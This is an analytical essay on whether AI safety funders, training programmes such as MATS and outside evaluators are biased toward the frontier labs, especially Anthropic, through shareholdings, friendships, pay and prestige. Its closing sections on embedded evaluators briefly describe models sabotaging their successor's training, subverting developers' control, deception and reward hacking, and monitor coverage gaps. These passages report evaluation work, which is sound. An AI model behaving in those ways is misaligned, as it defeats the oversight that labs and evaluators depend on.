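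Any estimate of what these stakes are worth needs a date, because their value can change quickly. Nolan reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November, and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. A 0.1% holding would have fallen from about $1.76 billion to around $1 billion over that period. Estimates of Moskovitz's stake from before the listing are therefore a poor guide to its current value.

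Moving shares to a nonprofit sends any profit on them to charity instead of to Moskovitz, but the charity still has a reason to care about the share price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation holds $1 billion of a lab's shares and one of its grantees is about to publish a report that will lower the price by 2%. The foundation will lose $20 million that it could have spent on malaria nets or more safety research, and its staff might mind this even more than a rich investor would. The foundation would have to sell the shares to end the conflict of interest.

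### Shared reasons or bent judgement?

These ties have two plausible explanations, and both could be partly true. One is that funders and lab founders reached similar views for the same reasons. Ten years ago, few people took the risks of advanced AI seriously, so those who did were likely to meet, share houses, marry, and fund or hire each other. The other is that affection, respect and the prospect of wealth made it easier for the funders to believe that their friends' company was good for the world.

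Personal ties to a lab do little to distinguish an independent funder from one biased by friendship. Suppose 60% of independent funders and 80% of biased ones would have a former leader working at a lab. Learning of such a tie should move someone who starts out undecided from 50% to only 57% confidence that the funder is biased. Now suppose the funder rejects strong proposals from critics of its friends' lab but funds similar criticism of rival labs. If 10% of independent funders and 50% of biased ones would do this, the probability of bias rises from 50% to 83%. All these figures are invented, but they show why a funder's behaviour should count for much more than its staff's family connections or other ties to a lab.

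The two explanations predict different behaviour in several areas:

| Evidence | Shared reasons | Bent judgement |
|---|---|---|
| When the views arose | Before the ties | After the ties, or more strongly as they grew |
| Grants to critics | Depend on the quality of the work, whichever lab it criticises | Harder to get for critics of Anthropic than for critics of its rivals |
| Advice to join labs | Changes with the job and with the lab's conduct | Keeps favouring Anthropic whatever it does |
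| Reaction when a lab weakens a commitment | The same for every lab | Milder for Anthropic |
| Shareholders' public positions | Unrelated to their shares | Opposed to rules that would lower the share price |

Open Philanthropy published its case for working closely with labs in 2017, four years before Anthropic had any shares to sell. This is evidence against the idea that the funders' views came from a financial interest. Owning shares could still make those views harder to abandon.

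Friendship is harder to rule out as a motive, because Karnofsky was already living with two OpenAI researchers when Open Philanthropy made its case for the partnership. Its reasoning also applied to DeepMind, but it formed a partnership only with the lab where Karnofsky's housemates worked. But there is an innocent explanation for this too, since DeepMind belonged to Google and hardly needed a grant, while OpenAI was a nonprofit that had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research.

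The record on grants to critics is mixed. Open Philanthropy's closeness to OpenAI didn't stop it from funding MIRI, whose staff were much more pessimistic, though in 2017 MIRI was known more for mathematical research than for attacking labs. Muehlhauser's team has since backed groups that propose rules most frontier labs oppose, but campaigners for a pause appear to have received little or nothing. None of this shows whether critics of Anthropic are treated differently from critics of its rivals. A fairer test would be whether Coefficient funds critics of Anthropic as readily as equally good critics of OpenAI.

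Advice to join labs is weaker evidence of bias, because people would often give it even if they weren't close to the labs. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours kept recommending jobs at Anthropic after critics complained that the company had moved from cautious research to selling models to Amazon and the military. Someone who thinks safety researchers are most useful where the most capable models are would give the same advice without having friends there. Detecting bias would require knowing what Anthropic would have to do before 80,000 Hours changed its advice.

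Carlsmith's reaction to Anthropic's weakened commitments fits either explanation. In a footnote to his announcement, he complained that the company had failed to define certain warning-sign tests by the time it trained models that needed them. It had also relaxed a security requirement to exclude theft by employees with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. He thought these choices might have been reasonable but had not looked into them in detail. He was more critical of Anthropic's past use of secret agreements to stop former staff from disparaging it, which he called bad.

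Carlsmith had studied catastrophic AI risk for years, so it is perhaps surprising that he had not examined these changes closely before joining Anthropic. But he drew attention to them himself, and concluded that they show the limits of relying on voluntary policies. Someone trying to protect the company would probably not have mentioned them. He is also only one person, and his footnote doesn't show how Open Philanthropy would have reacted if OpenAI had made the same changes.

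### An investor who wants training to stop

Tallinn is the clearest evidence that owning Anthropic shares doesn't determine what a funder says. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if AI escapes human control. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called for a halt to AI training and described the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

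Tallinn was therefore praising a government for blocking a product of a company in which he reportedly owns billions of dollars of shares. He was one of Anthropic's largest early backers, but he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which now funds campaigning against labs like Anthropic, including through its $200,000 grant to PauseAI US.

Tallinn more likely supports a halt despite his Anthropic shares than because of them. Investors value the company at around $1 trillion largely because they expect it to keep growing, and a long halt to training would make that growth much harder. A halt could also benefit Anthropic, because Tallinn said existing models could stay in use. The company could go on selling them while new competitors had no way to catch up. Dina noted that some people dismiss the industry's calls for regulation as attempts by the biggest developers to protect their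 lead, and others dismiss its warnings as hype.

He may also be unusual. His outspokenness shows that owning shares doesn't always determine an investor's opinions, but one example is no reason to think that Moskovitz or any other shareholder is equally unaffected. We also can't tell from his statements which projects SFF's advisers find promising.

### Carlsmith's case for joining a lab he fears

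Carlsmith gave the fullest defence of the view that safety-minded people should work closely with Anthropic. But he also wrote that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could cause this or play an important part in it. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of them try.

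He joined anyway because other companies will keep going if Anthropic stops. A safety-minded lab can study the most capable models and publish the results. It can also demonstrate dangerous behaviour, test good industry practices, and give governments credible evidence of a threat. He thought these benefits probably outweighed the harm Anthropic does by intensifying competition and speeding up AI, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

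Carlsmith also argued that even if Anthropic does more harm than good overall, a particular employee may still do more good than harm there. He believed this was true of people he knew at institutions he considered worse than Anthropic. His job would be to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave, and he thought he was unusually well placed to do that.

He also answered people who think safety work should concentrate on stopping the labs. He supports a global agreement to hold back superintelligence, but argued that most such plans only delay it, and that somebody has to use the extra time to learn how to make the systems safe. He added that people inside labs can help bring about an agreement by sharing evidence of danger. He argued that Anthropic couldn't hold back superintelligence by stopping alone, because some of its competitors would carry on regardless. He still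 thought Anthropic might reach a point where it should drop out of the race anyway, and wished he were more confident that it would.

One reader found Carlsmith's post "incredible" because it read as a complete justification for not working at Anthropic, written by someone who had concluded the opposite. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections and the answers differently. The second reader's point seems fair, but bias could affect that weighing. Nobody has measured how much good a cautious lab does or how much it speeds up the race, so two well-informed people can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Carlsmith distrusted any argument that relies on Anthropic doing good things at great commercial cost.

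Karnofsky's view of when a lab should pause leaves similar room for bias. In the comments under Carlsmith's post, a reader quoted an interview in which Karnofsky said, speaking only for himself, that he would not set a fixed level of capability at which to pause. He would pause if there were concrete signs that a very powerful AI was malign. In unclear cases, he would ask whether pausing would persuade governments and rivals to act or merely get the company laughed at. That is a sensible question, but answering it takes political guesswork, and someone whose spouse, friends and colleagues run the company may find it easier to guess that pausing would achieve nothing.

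One commenter also asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting shares when his work might show that further training was unsafe. He acknowledged that choosing safety could cost employees a lot of money, especially if it meant leaving the race, and that this could bias them. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question open, citing what he could donate, his own security and his family.

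Another Anthropic employee in the thread thought shares had a tiny effect compared with their social environment, a secure and prestigious job, and the wish not to hurt people's feelings. A sceptic replied that people often don't notice what influences them. If the employee was right, critics who concentrate on Moskovitz's and Tallinn's holdings have picked the smaller problem. Friendship and a shared social life would matter more, as in Kwak's account of bank regulators, and moving shares to a nonprofit wouldn't change either.

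### Do critics describe the funder's views correctly?

The argument that Coefficient thinks like Anthropic depends on knowing what Coefficient's leaders think. In a recent forum exchange, a critic defended an unflattering description of the outlook common among effective altruist leaders. The critic admitted that the description was partly a straw man but considered it reasonably accurate for Anthropic's leaders, and offered only a best guess about Berger.

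Someone else objected that Berger's beliefs were irrelevant. Karnofsky, Carlsmith and a few colleagues had worked out Open Philanthropy's view of AI years earlier, so people take criticism of that view as criticism of them. Several of them have since left, and losing senior people can change an organisation a great deal.

The critic replied that a successor's beliefs are better evidence about an organisation's surroundings than its founder's are. The critic still approved of much of what Karnofsky had done for the funder's culture. The critic had also come to believe that many people one level below Berger, Moskovitz and Dario Amodei held more reasonable views, but that those views had surprisingly little effect on priorities.

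The two sides were partly describing different things. Carlsmith's post and Open Philanthropy's old research reports show what some influential staff believed, but not how Berger and Moskovitz choose between proposals today. They contain much more alarm about the labs than the usual caricature suggests. A critic who says Coefficient shares Anthropic's outlook needs to specify whose outlook and on which question. Carlsmith, for example, thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and might have pushed harder for regulation.

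The critic also claimed to have predicted Moskovitz's break with the rationalists by watching how Anthropic's place in the community was changing, without knowing his particular views. The critic attributed both that break and Open Philanthropy's AI strategy to a wider habit of seeking power and influence to do good. The objector saw no reason to assume they had the same cause. Moskovitz's stated reasons support the objector, since they concerned controversy and the attention it takes up.

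### "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation"

Berger made his denial when asked about the hostility between the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the impression that Coefficient sided with Anthropic. He told Smith that Coefficient doesn't have "the same personal stakes in those discussions as the other players". Coefficient tries to share notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on AI and disease. He also argued that philanthropy should help build guardrails for AI because "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves.

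Much of the record supports him. Most of Coefficient's money comes from a fortune made at Facebook, and it gives large sums to global health and animal welfare, in which Anthropic has no obvious interest. Its policy grantees have promoted rules that the labs opposed. These facts would be surprising if Coefficient had been set up to serve Anthropic.

But a funder can be independent in these ways and still judge one lab more favourably than the others. Berger's remark about personal stakes is also hard to apply to everyone connected with Coefficient, since Moskovitz invested in Anthropic and Coefficient's most influential former leader is married to Anthropic's president.

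The relationship may also soon get closer. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two organisations likely to handle most of the new giving from AI fortunes. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave money to a lab to influence it. Coefficient may soon depend on people at a lab for part of its budget, which would give it a new reason to avoid offending them.

### The break with Anthropic in 2026

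Events around Anthropic's stock-market listing suggest that friendship and money have not made the whole field loyal to the company. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns. On the day the shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on using AI systems to autonomously build more powerful ones. Adler, who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

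Anthropic answered that it was still trying to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. This is close to Carlsmith's main reason for thinking the company does more good than harm, so the break was partly over the belief that had brought funders and the lab together. People who once accepted that belief, including some who had worked at labs, changed their minds after looking at Anthropic's conduct. If they had held it only to protect friends or investments, their minds would probably have been harder to change.

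The break weakens the strongest versions of the capture claim, including the idea that everyone in AI safety seeks Anthropic's approval. A researcher can now earn respect from part of the community by opposing the company.

The break weakens the narrower claim about funding much less, because most of the critics Nolan described were individuals who did not need a grant to speak out. The director of a nonprofit that gets most of its budget from Coefficient may agree with everything Adler said and still choose a project that causes less trouble.

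The break came only after Anthropic had grown from a small research group into one of the most valuable companies in the world. If the critics are right about the company, their disapproval could have affected its hiring and reputation more in its early years. The critics may be wrong, however, in which case Carlsmith and Karnofsky may be doing more good inside the company than they could have done by joining the protest.

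## How do prestige and careers draw researchers toward the labs?

Critics' disapproval can hurt a lab's hiring only if researchers care what their peers think. AI safety researchers have good reason to care, because it is very hard to tell whether a piece of research has made AI safer. Someone choosing a job or research topic will sensibly look at what respected people have chosen, and many of those people work at frontier labs.

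### How copying and early success build prestige

Copying others can be reasonable for each person and still mislead the whole group, a problem economists call an information cascade. Suppose researchers choose one after another between a lab and a nonprofit, and one of the two is the better place to do safety work. Each researcher has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time, and can see what earlier researchers chose but not why. If the first two choose the lab, the third should choose it too, even with a hunch in favour of the nonprofit, because two hunches outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, so the fourth and everyone afterwards face the same decision.

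If people with evenly balanced evidence follow their own hunch, the chance that the group settles on the better option is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%.

So about 31% of the time nearly everyone makes the wrong choice, no matter how many people join. A majority vote among 101 people judging independently would be right about 98% of the time. A cascade ends when people can see how earlier choices turned out, but safety researchers can rarely see this.

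Early success also tends to lead to more success. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He named the effect after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. He saw some benefit in it, since readers with too many papers need a way to choose. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won or narrowly missed an early grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding, partly because the narrow losers applied less often.

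The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu treated scientific standing as a kind of capital in a 1975 essay, *The Specificity of the Scientific Field*. Scientists build it up, invest it in topics they expect to bring recognition, and use it to get posts and influence what counts as good science. Bourdieu thought recognition had to come from other scientists, who are also rivals and so have a reason to look for mistakes.

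AI safety researchers can also win recognition from machine-learning researchers who care little about safety. A paper on making models follow instructions more reliably may impress both groups, while an argument that nobody should build the next model will impress only some safety researchers. Researchers who want to build a reputation quickly therefore have a reason to prefer work that appeals to both groups, even if the other work is equally valuable.

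Academic standing in AI now leads to company jobs more than to university ones. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia. Companies' own research also attracts a lot of attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers had fallen slightly since 2020, while the field's engagement with them had grown. Such papers may get more citations because they are better, or because only companies can afford the experiments.

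### What the labs offer

Pay is the easiest part of the labs' appeal to measure. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked academic papers to US Census Bureau employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index on where people go after a doctorate in AI. Pay in the table is in 2015 dollars.

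| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers working in industry | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
| New AI PhDs entering industry | 40.9% (2011) | 70.7% (2022) |
| New AI PhDs entering academia | 41.6% (2011) | 20.0% (2022) |
| Pay of the top 1% in industry | $595,000 (2001) | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Pay of the top 1% in universities | $301,000 (2001) | $392,000 (2021) |

The pay gap between industry and universities grew from $294,000 to about $1.55 million at the top, but it is much smaller for most researchers. In 2011–2021, men working on AI earned an average of about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000.

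Researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry saw their earnings rise 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained about six times as many patents. If safety researchers behave the same way, a move to a lab takes much of their work out of public view. Their publishing may fall less, because labs publish a good deal of their safety research.

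These figures are an imperfect guide to AI safety. The earnings data stop in 2021, before ChatGPT. Akcigit and colleagues found that the growing movement to industry was mainly to firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, which describes Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. They also compared industry with universities, but a safety nonprofit with a large grant may pay better than a university.

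Pay at the labs has continued to rise. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had paid retention bonuses as high as $1.5 million. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers trainees $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, so a bonus that size would cover one trainee's stipend for 25 years. Trained researchers at nonprofits earn more than trainees, but a newcomer deciding what to aim for will notice the difference. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that some researchers also wanted equity in companies like Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public.

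Computing power and access to models may attract people who worry about AI more than money does. MATS gives each trainee $8,000 a month for computing, which is more than it pays them to live on but little by a lab's standards. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article from 爱范儿 on how AI companies are emptying universities, reports that academic labs built about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s and less than 10% in the 2020s. When the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined DeepMind, she explained that she needed data, computing power and a budget for frontier safety research. Lab staff can also study models before release, which outsiders can do only with the lab's permission.

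Researchers who get used to such resources may find it hard to leave. 张 reported in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that Joey Gonzalez, another Berkeley computer scientist, expected most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there. He said it would be very difficult to give up a company's resources and return to graduate students with very little equipment.

However, Pamela Mishkin, who once led OpenAI's economic research team, said in Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* that the kind of internal data companies share is less useful for predicting job losses than outsiders may assume. Lab access is probably much more useful for studying how a model deceives people than for studying its effects on the economy.

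Colleagues are another reason to join a lab. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which lab staff described leaders who raised worries about AI automating its own research and encouraged staff to discuss them. Academics described a more sceptical culture, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem. Lab staff also said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. These departures leave universities a little more sceptical, which gives the remaining believers more reason to leave.

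A lab job also makes a researcher's impact easy to see. A method that a lab adopts can reach millions of people with the next model, while years may pass before anyone uses a nonprofit's paper. But seeing that a lab used a method is much easier than telling whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

People outside AI safety admire these jobs too. Habryka called well-paid machine-learning jobs in industry "among the most prestigious and most highly paid roles in the world". The Nobel laureate John Jumper moved from Google to Anthropic in 2026. According to 爱范儿, a rough count by The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati joked that academia had a new meme, "I'm joining Anthropic".

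### Where do MATS graduates go?

MATS is a good place to look for these pressures because newcomers go through it before their first jobs in the field. In the *AI safety undervalues founders* thread, Kidd estimated that 22% of its alumni do safety work at for-profit companies and about 2% work on making AI more capable at frontier labs. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* counts 446 fellows so far, which would make these groups roughly 98 and 9 people. The 98 would include anyone at companies like Goodfire and Apollo, so fewer than that do safety work at frontier labs.

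About 80% of MATS alumni work on AI safety or security, so by Kidd's estimate nearly three quarters of those still in the field work outside for-profit companies, for example at nonprofits or in government. This is fairly strong evidence against the sceptic's claim that MATS mainly trains people for the labs. But if the labs hire the most capable graduates, a headcount will understate their share of the field's talent.

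A rough staffing estimate in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If the labs' safety teams contain only a few hundred people, even a few dozen MATS graduates could make up a noticeable share of them.

MATS's published figures don't show how many of its alumni work at frontier labs. *Apply to MATS 9.0* counts more than 200 alumni at a group of employers that includes nonprofits and government bodies as well as labs. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. The survey's employment categories overlap too much to show each employer's share, and MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

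Placement figures can also understate the labs' pull, because many people who want a lab job don't get one. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that most scholars in that group aimed for a frontier lab, but found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded. By December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had not found work. A researcher may spend a year on projects chosen to impress Anthropic, then become independent and never appear in a count of lab staff.

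### What is MATS selecting for?

Kidd said MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% to 4.3% for participants, and from 100% in 2022 to 27% for winter 2026 for mentors. Over the same period, MATS moved from theoretical towards empirical projects. Kidd thought this shift explained much of what Habryka saw as a decline in quality.

Habryka complained that by the end of the MATS programme half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk". Kidd denied this. He accepted that participants now spend more time on machine-learning experiments and less on strategy, but considered this an improvement. MATS had tried workshops and reading groups on strategy, but few people took much part.

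The person who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts partly supported each side. Some people in the eighth seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it, and a significant minority had apparently pre-ordered Yudkowsky's new book on it. Another commenter suggested a less worrying explanation for any change: the first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years and had been waiting for such a programme, and once those people had attended, larger cohorts had to include more newcomers.

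Habryka thought applicants and mentors valued engineering skills because of demand from the labs, since the organisations with the most money want to hire machine-learning researchers. He expected this to produce plenty of "line-worker talent" but too few people able to decide what the field should do. Kidd replied that most technical mentors, including ones Habryka admired, cared mainly about research ability and thought people could learn strategy on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can, but was reluctant to recruit anyone who didn't care deeply about the danger from AI.

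Mentors would favour strong engineers and rate them highly under both explanations. MATS could help distinguish the two by comparing mentors who work at labs with mentors who have no lab ties. If both groups want the same skills, the work itself probably requires them. If the mentors at labs want engineers and the others mostly want something else, Habryka's explanation looks better.

The selection process for summer 2026 shows what MATS now measures. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places, an offer rate of about 5.5%. For the empirical track, an AI model graded applicants against written criteria, and MATS combined the grades like this:

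Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up 50% of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The formula had no separate score for understanding why AI might be dangerous, although applicants answered questions about their motivation in the first stage and mentors made the final choices.

MATS also adjusted applicants' research scores by how close their experience was to the projects they applied for, multiplying the score by 1 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. A research score of 9 out of 10 would add 4.5 points to an applicant's total with direct experience, but only 2.7 with distant experience. The applicant with distant experience would need a technical score about five points higher to make up the difference. This is a sensible way to find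 people who can start quickly, but it favours those who already do similar work to current mentors.

Kidd expected mentors to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over some experimental work. That would weaken the pressure Habryka described, at least if the labs also needed fewer engineers.

### Quick projects and slow thinking

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, disagreed with both men about what MATS should look for. He wasn't convinced that technical researchers need to care about existential risk. He wanted people determined to understand how intelligence works. He saw little sign of them at MATS's most recent poster session, where most projects looked "shallow" to him, but he acknowledged that he had only skimmed them and that three months is very little time for deep scientific work.

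Ngo contrasted this with his own internship under the AI safety researcher Owain Evans in 2017. He spent three months mostly sitting and thinking, and produced some blog posts but nothing very "legible", meaning easy for outsiders to recognise as an achievement. He thought the time had helped him think more deeply afterwards. Ngo had warned that participants' careers benefit more from legible projects than from time spent thinking.

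Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick project has an 80% chance of producing a paper worth 1 to the field, while a deep one has a 15% chance of producing a paper worth 10. On average, the deep project is worth 1.5 to the field and the quick one 0.8. But if employers mostly notice whether an applicant has published a paper, the quick project is more than five times as likely to help the researcher get a job. Funders and doctoral programmes also look for papers, so they create the same incentive as the labs.

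In the survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Skills were the most common answer, but CVs, connections and references together got 75 mentions. These three are how one early success leads to another, as Merton described. They also give people with little interest in safety a reason to want a place at MATS, which was part of Habryka's worry.

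The pressure for quick results may ease for those who stay longer. Kidd said MATS had accepted 75% of participants into its latest six-month extension, so competition for the extra time might not be fierce. Another commenter asked how many had applied, since people who expected to be refused might not have tried. An applicant with no technical background reported struggling to find a mentor who would allow time to think before settling on a hypothesis.

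### Do researchers outrank founders?

Kidd originally complained about a different prestige gradient, which favours researchers and prolific writers over founders. He thought the field admired "wizard power", such as making an original discovery, more than "king power", such as raising an army of researchers. In his view, podcasts and career advisers mostly celebrate researchers, who also get better access to the offices where funders and influential people meet. A fellow field-builder knew several very competent organisers who had given up on the community, partly because it looked down on operations work. The Redwood leader agreed that low prestige made it harder for MATS to hire.

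A MATS mentor disagreed, saying that founding an organisation was already "pretty high status", at least for people who seem to be succeeding. Another commenter pointed out that the most obvious founders in AI safety are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. They have enormous standing, so founders as such don't seem to lack esteem. But Kidd had a different group in mind, including people who run training programmes and advocacy groups.

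Kidd's claim is about a person's role, so it is compatible with the claim that prestige favours the labs, which is about their employer. A researcher at Anthropic may gain prestige from both role and employer, while the founder of a small training programme loses out on both. The two effects can also reinforce each other. Someone who decides against founding an organisation because research is more respected will probably look for a research job, and many of the most admired ones are at labs.

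But raising founders' status would not by itself weaken the labs' pull. Founders would still need money and recognition, and could get both by selling to a lab. MATS has acted on Kidd's concern by adding a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. The number of organisations its graduates start would be weaker evidence on this question than whether labs have a use for those organisations.

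### Does safety work belong where the models are?

The pull of prestige toward the labs would do little harm if safety researchers were most useful there. Some experiments do need a frontier model and a great deal of computing, which supports Dragan's reason for joining DeepMind. Insiders can also put pressure on their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt within their own companies. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, key staff who still worked there publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). A lab may find such people harder to ignore than outside critics because it has spent so much to recruit them.

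Habryka doubted that years of safety work inside labs had achieved much. He argued in 2025 that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's models and as likely to be safe if scaled up to superintelligence. He also thought that researchers at the labs had pressured many people to understate the risks. Kidd saw some value in Anthropic's safety work and wanted more of it. Habryka's comparison would be strong evidence if it held up, but a model's behavior today is weak evidence of how a far more capable successor would behave. Moonshot may also have benefited from methods that Western labs had published.

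Even if lab work is useful, too many people may choose it. Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. He listed groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company and "bad status dynamics" among the possible harms. He decided that his particular job was worth taking even though it added to the problem, and noted that having many safety-minded colleagues in one place also has advantages. Even if each recruit is right to make a similar choice, the field can still end up with too few people in government or at nonprofits. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warned that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

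Joining a lab can also change what a researcher says in public. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval for writing about his work there, but can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected some informal pressure, and said that losing the ability to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. Knowing that people absorb the views of those around them, he was glad to have published many of his own before he joined. Someone who goes to a lab straight from a training programme has had much less time to publish their own views.

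Recruiting people to AI safety can even help the labs build more capable AI. A commenter in Kidd's thread had spent much of 2018–2020 helping MIRI recruit at workshops. The participant this person most clearly influenced seemed uninterested in AI safety at first, then decided to work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing so in 2025. The commenter called this "paradoxical impact", by analogy with drugs that have the opposite of their intended effect. Recruiters know little about the people they persuade and have almost no control over what those people do next.

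Kidd estimated in reply that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier labs. By his figures, for each of these alumni, about 40 others do safety work, including about 11 at companies. To cancel out the benefit, the capabilities researchers would have to do, on average, about 40 times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good. That seems unlikely for most of them, though one exceptional researcher could do far more harm than the average. The commenter thought MIRI's workshops had probably done more good than harm, and made no claim about MATS.

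The calculation also assumes that safety work at companies is beneficial, and Kidd accepted that this could look different later. When MIRI ran its workshops, the safety community did not yet regard OpenAI as a pariah, and he thought some companies that MATS alumni were joining might become pariahs too. Less than a year later, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, and argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. His move shows that people can leave the labs for less lucrative safety work, and he will bring knowledge of how a lab operates that few outsiders have.

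## Can evaluators stay independent of the labs they check?

Benton left a lab to join METR, but METR still needs the labs' permission to do much of its work, and the labs set the terms. An evaluator may also depend on a lab for money, either directly or through donors who own shares in the lab. METR refuses payment from the labs it examines, but a lab can still deny it access.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the labs

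Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A lab may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a badly behaved model could do serious harm in that time, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs. According to Apollo, the behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

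An evaluator that needs this kind of access has a reason to avoid upsetting the lab, even if it cares only about safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a harsh finding would do 5 units of good and that future access to the lab is worth 20. If the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab will respond by ending its access, the expected loss is 6, so it should soften the finding. At 20%, the expected loss is 4, so it should publish. The lab doesn't have to make a threat, because the decision depends on what the evaluator believes the lab would do.

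### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The next month, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants outsiders to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

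EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive material, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stressed that it cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

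Anthropic also set the conditions that an independent evaluator should not hold shares in the company it examines, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the condition on shares. Operational independence is harder for any embedded evaluator, because it works in the lab's building and uses the lab's computers.

### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar promise in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

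Transluce described its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking. They can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests to see more. Transluce wrote that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about internal-only models.

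Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
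|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Material needed for agreed questions | A few models, selected tests and records |
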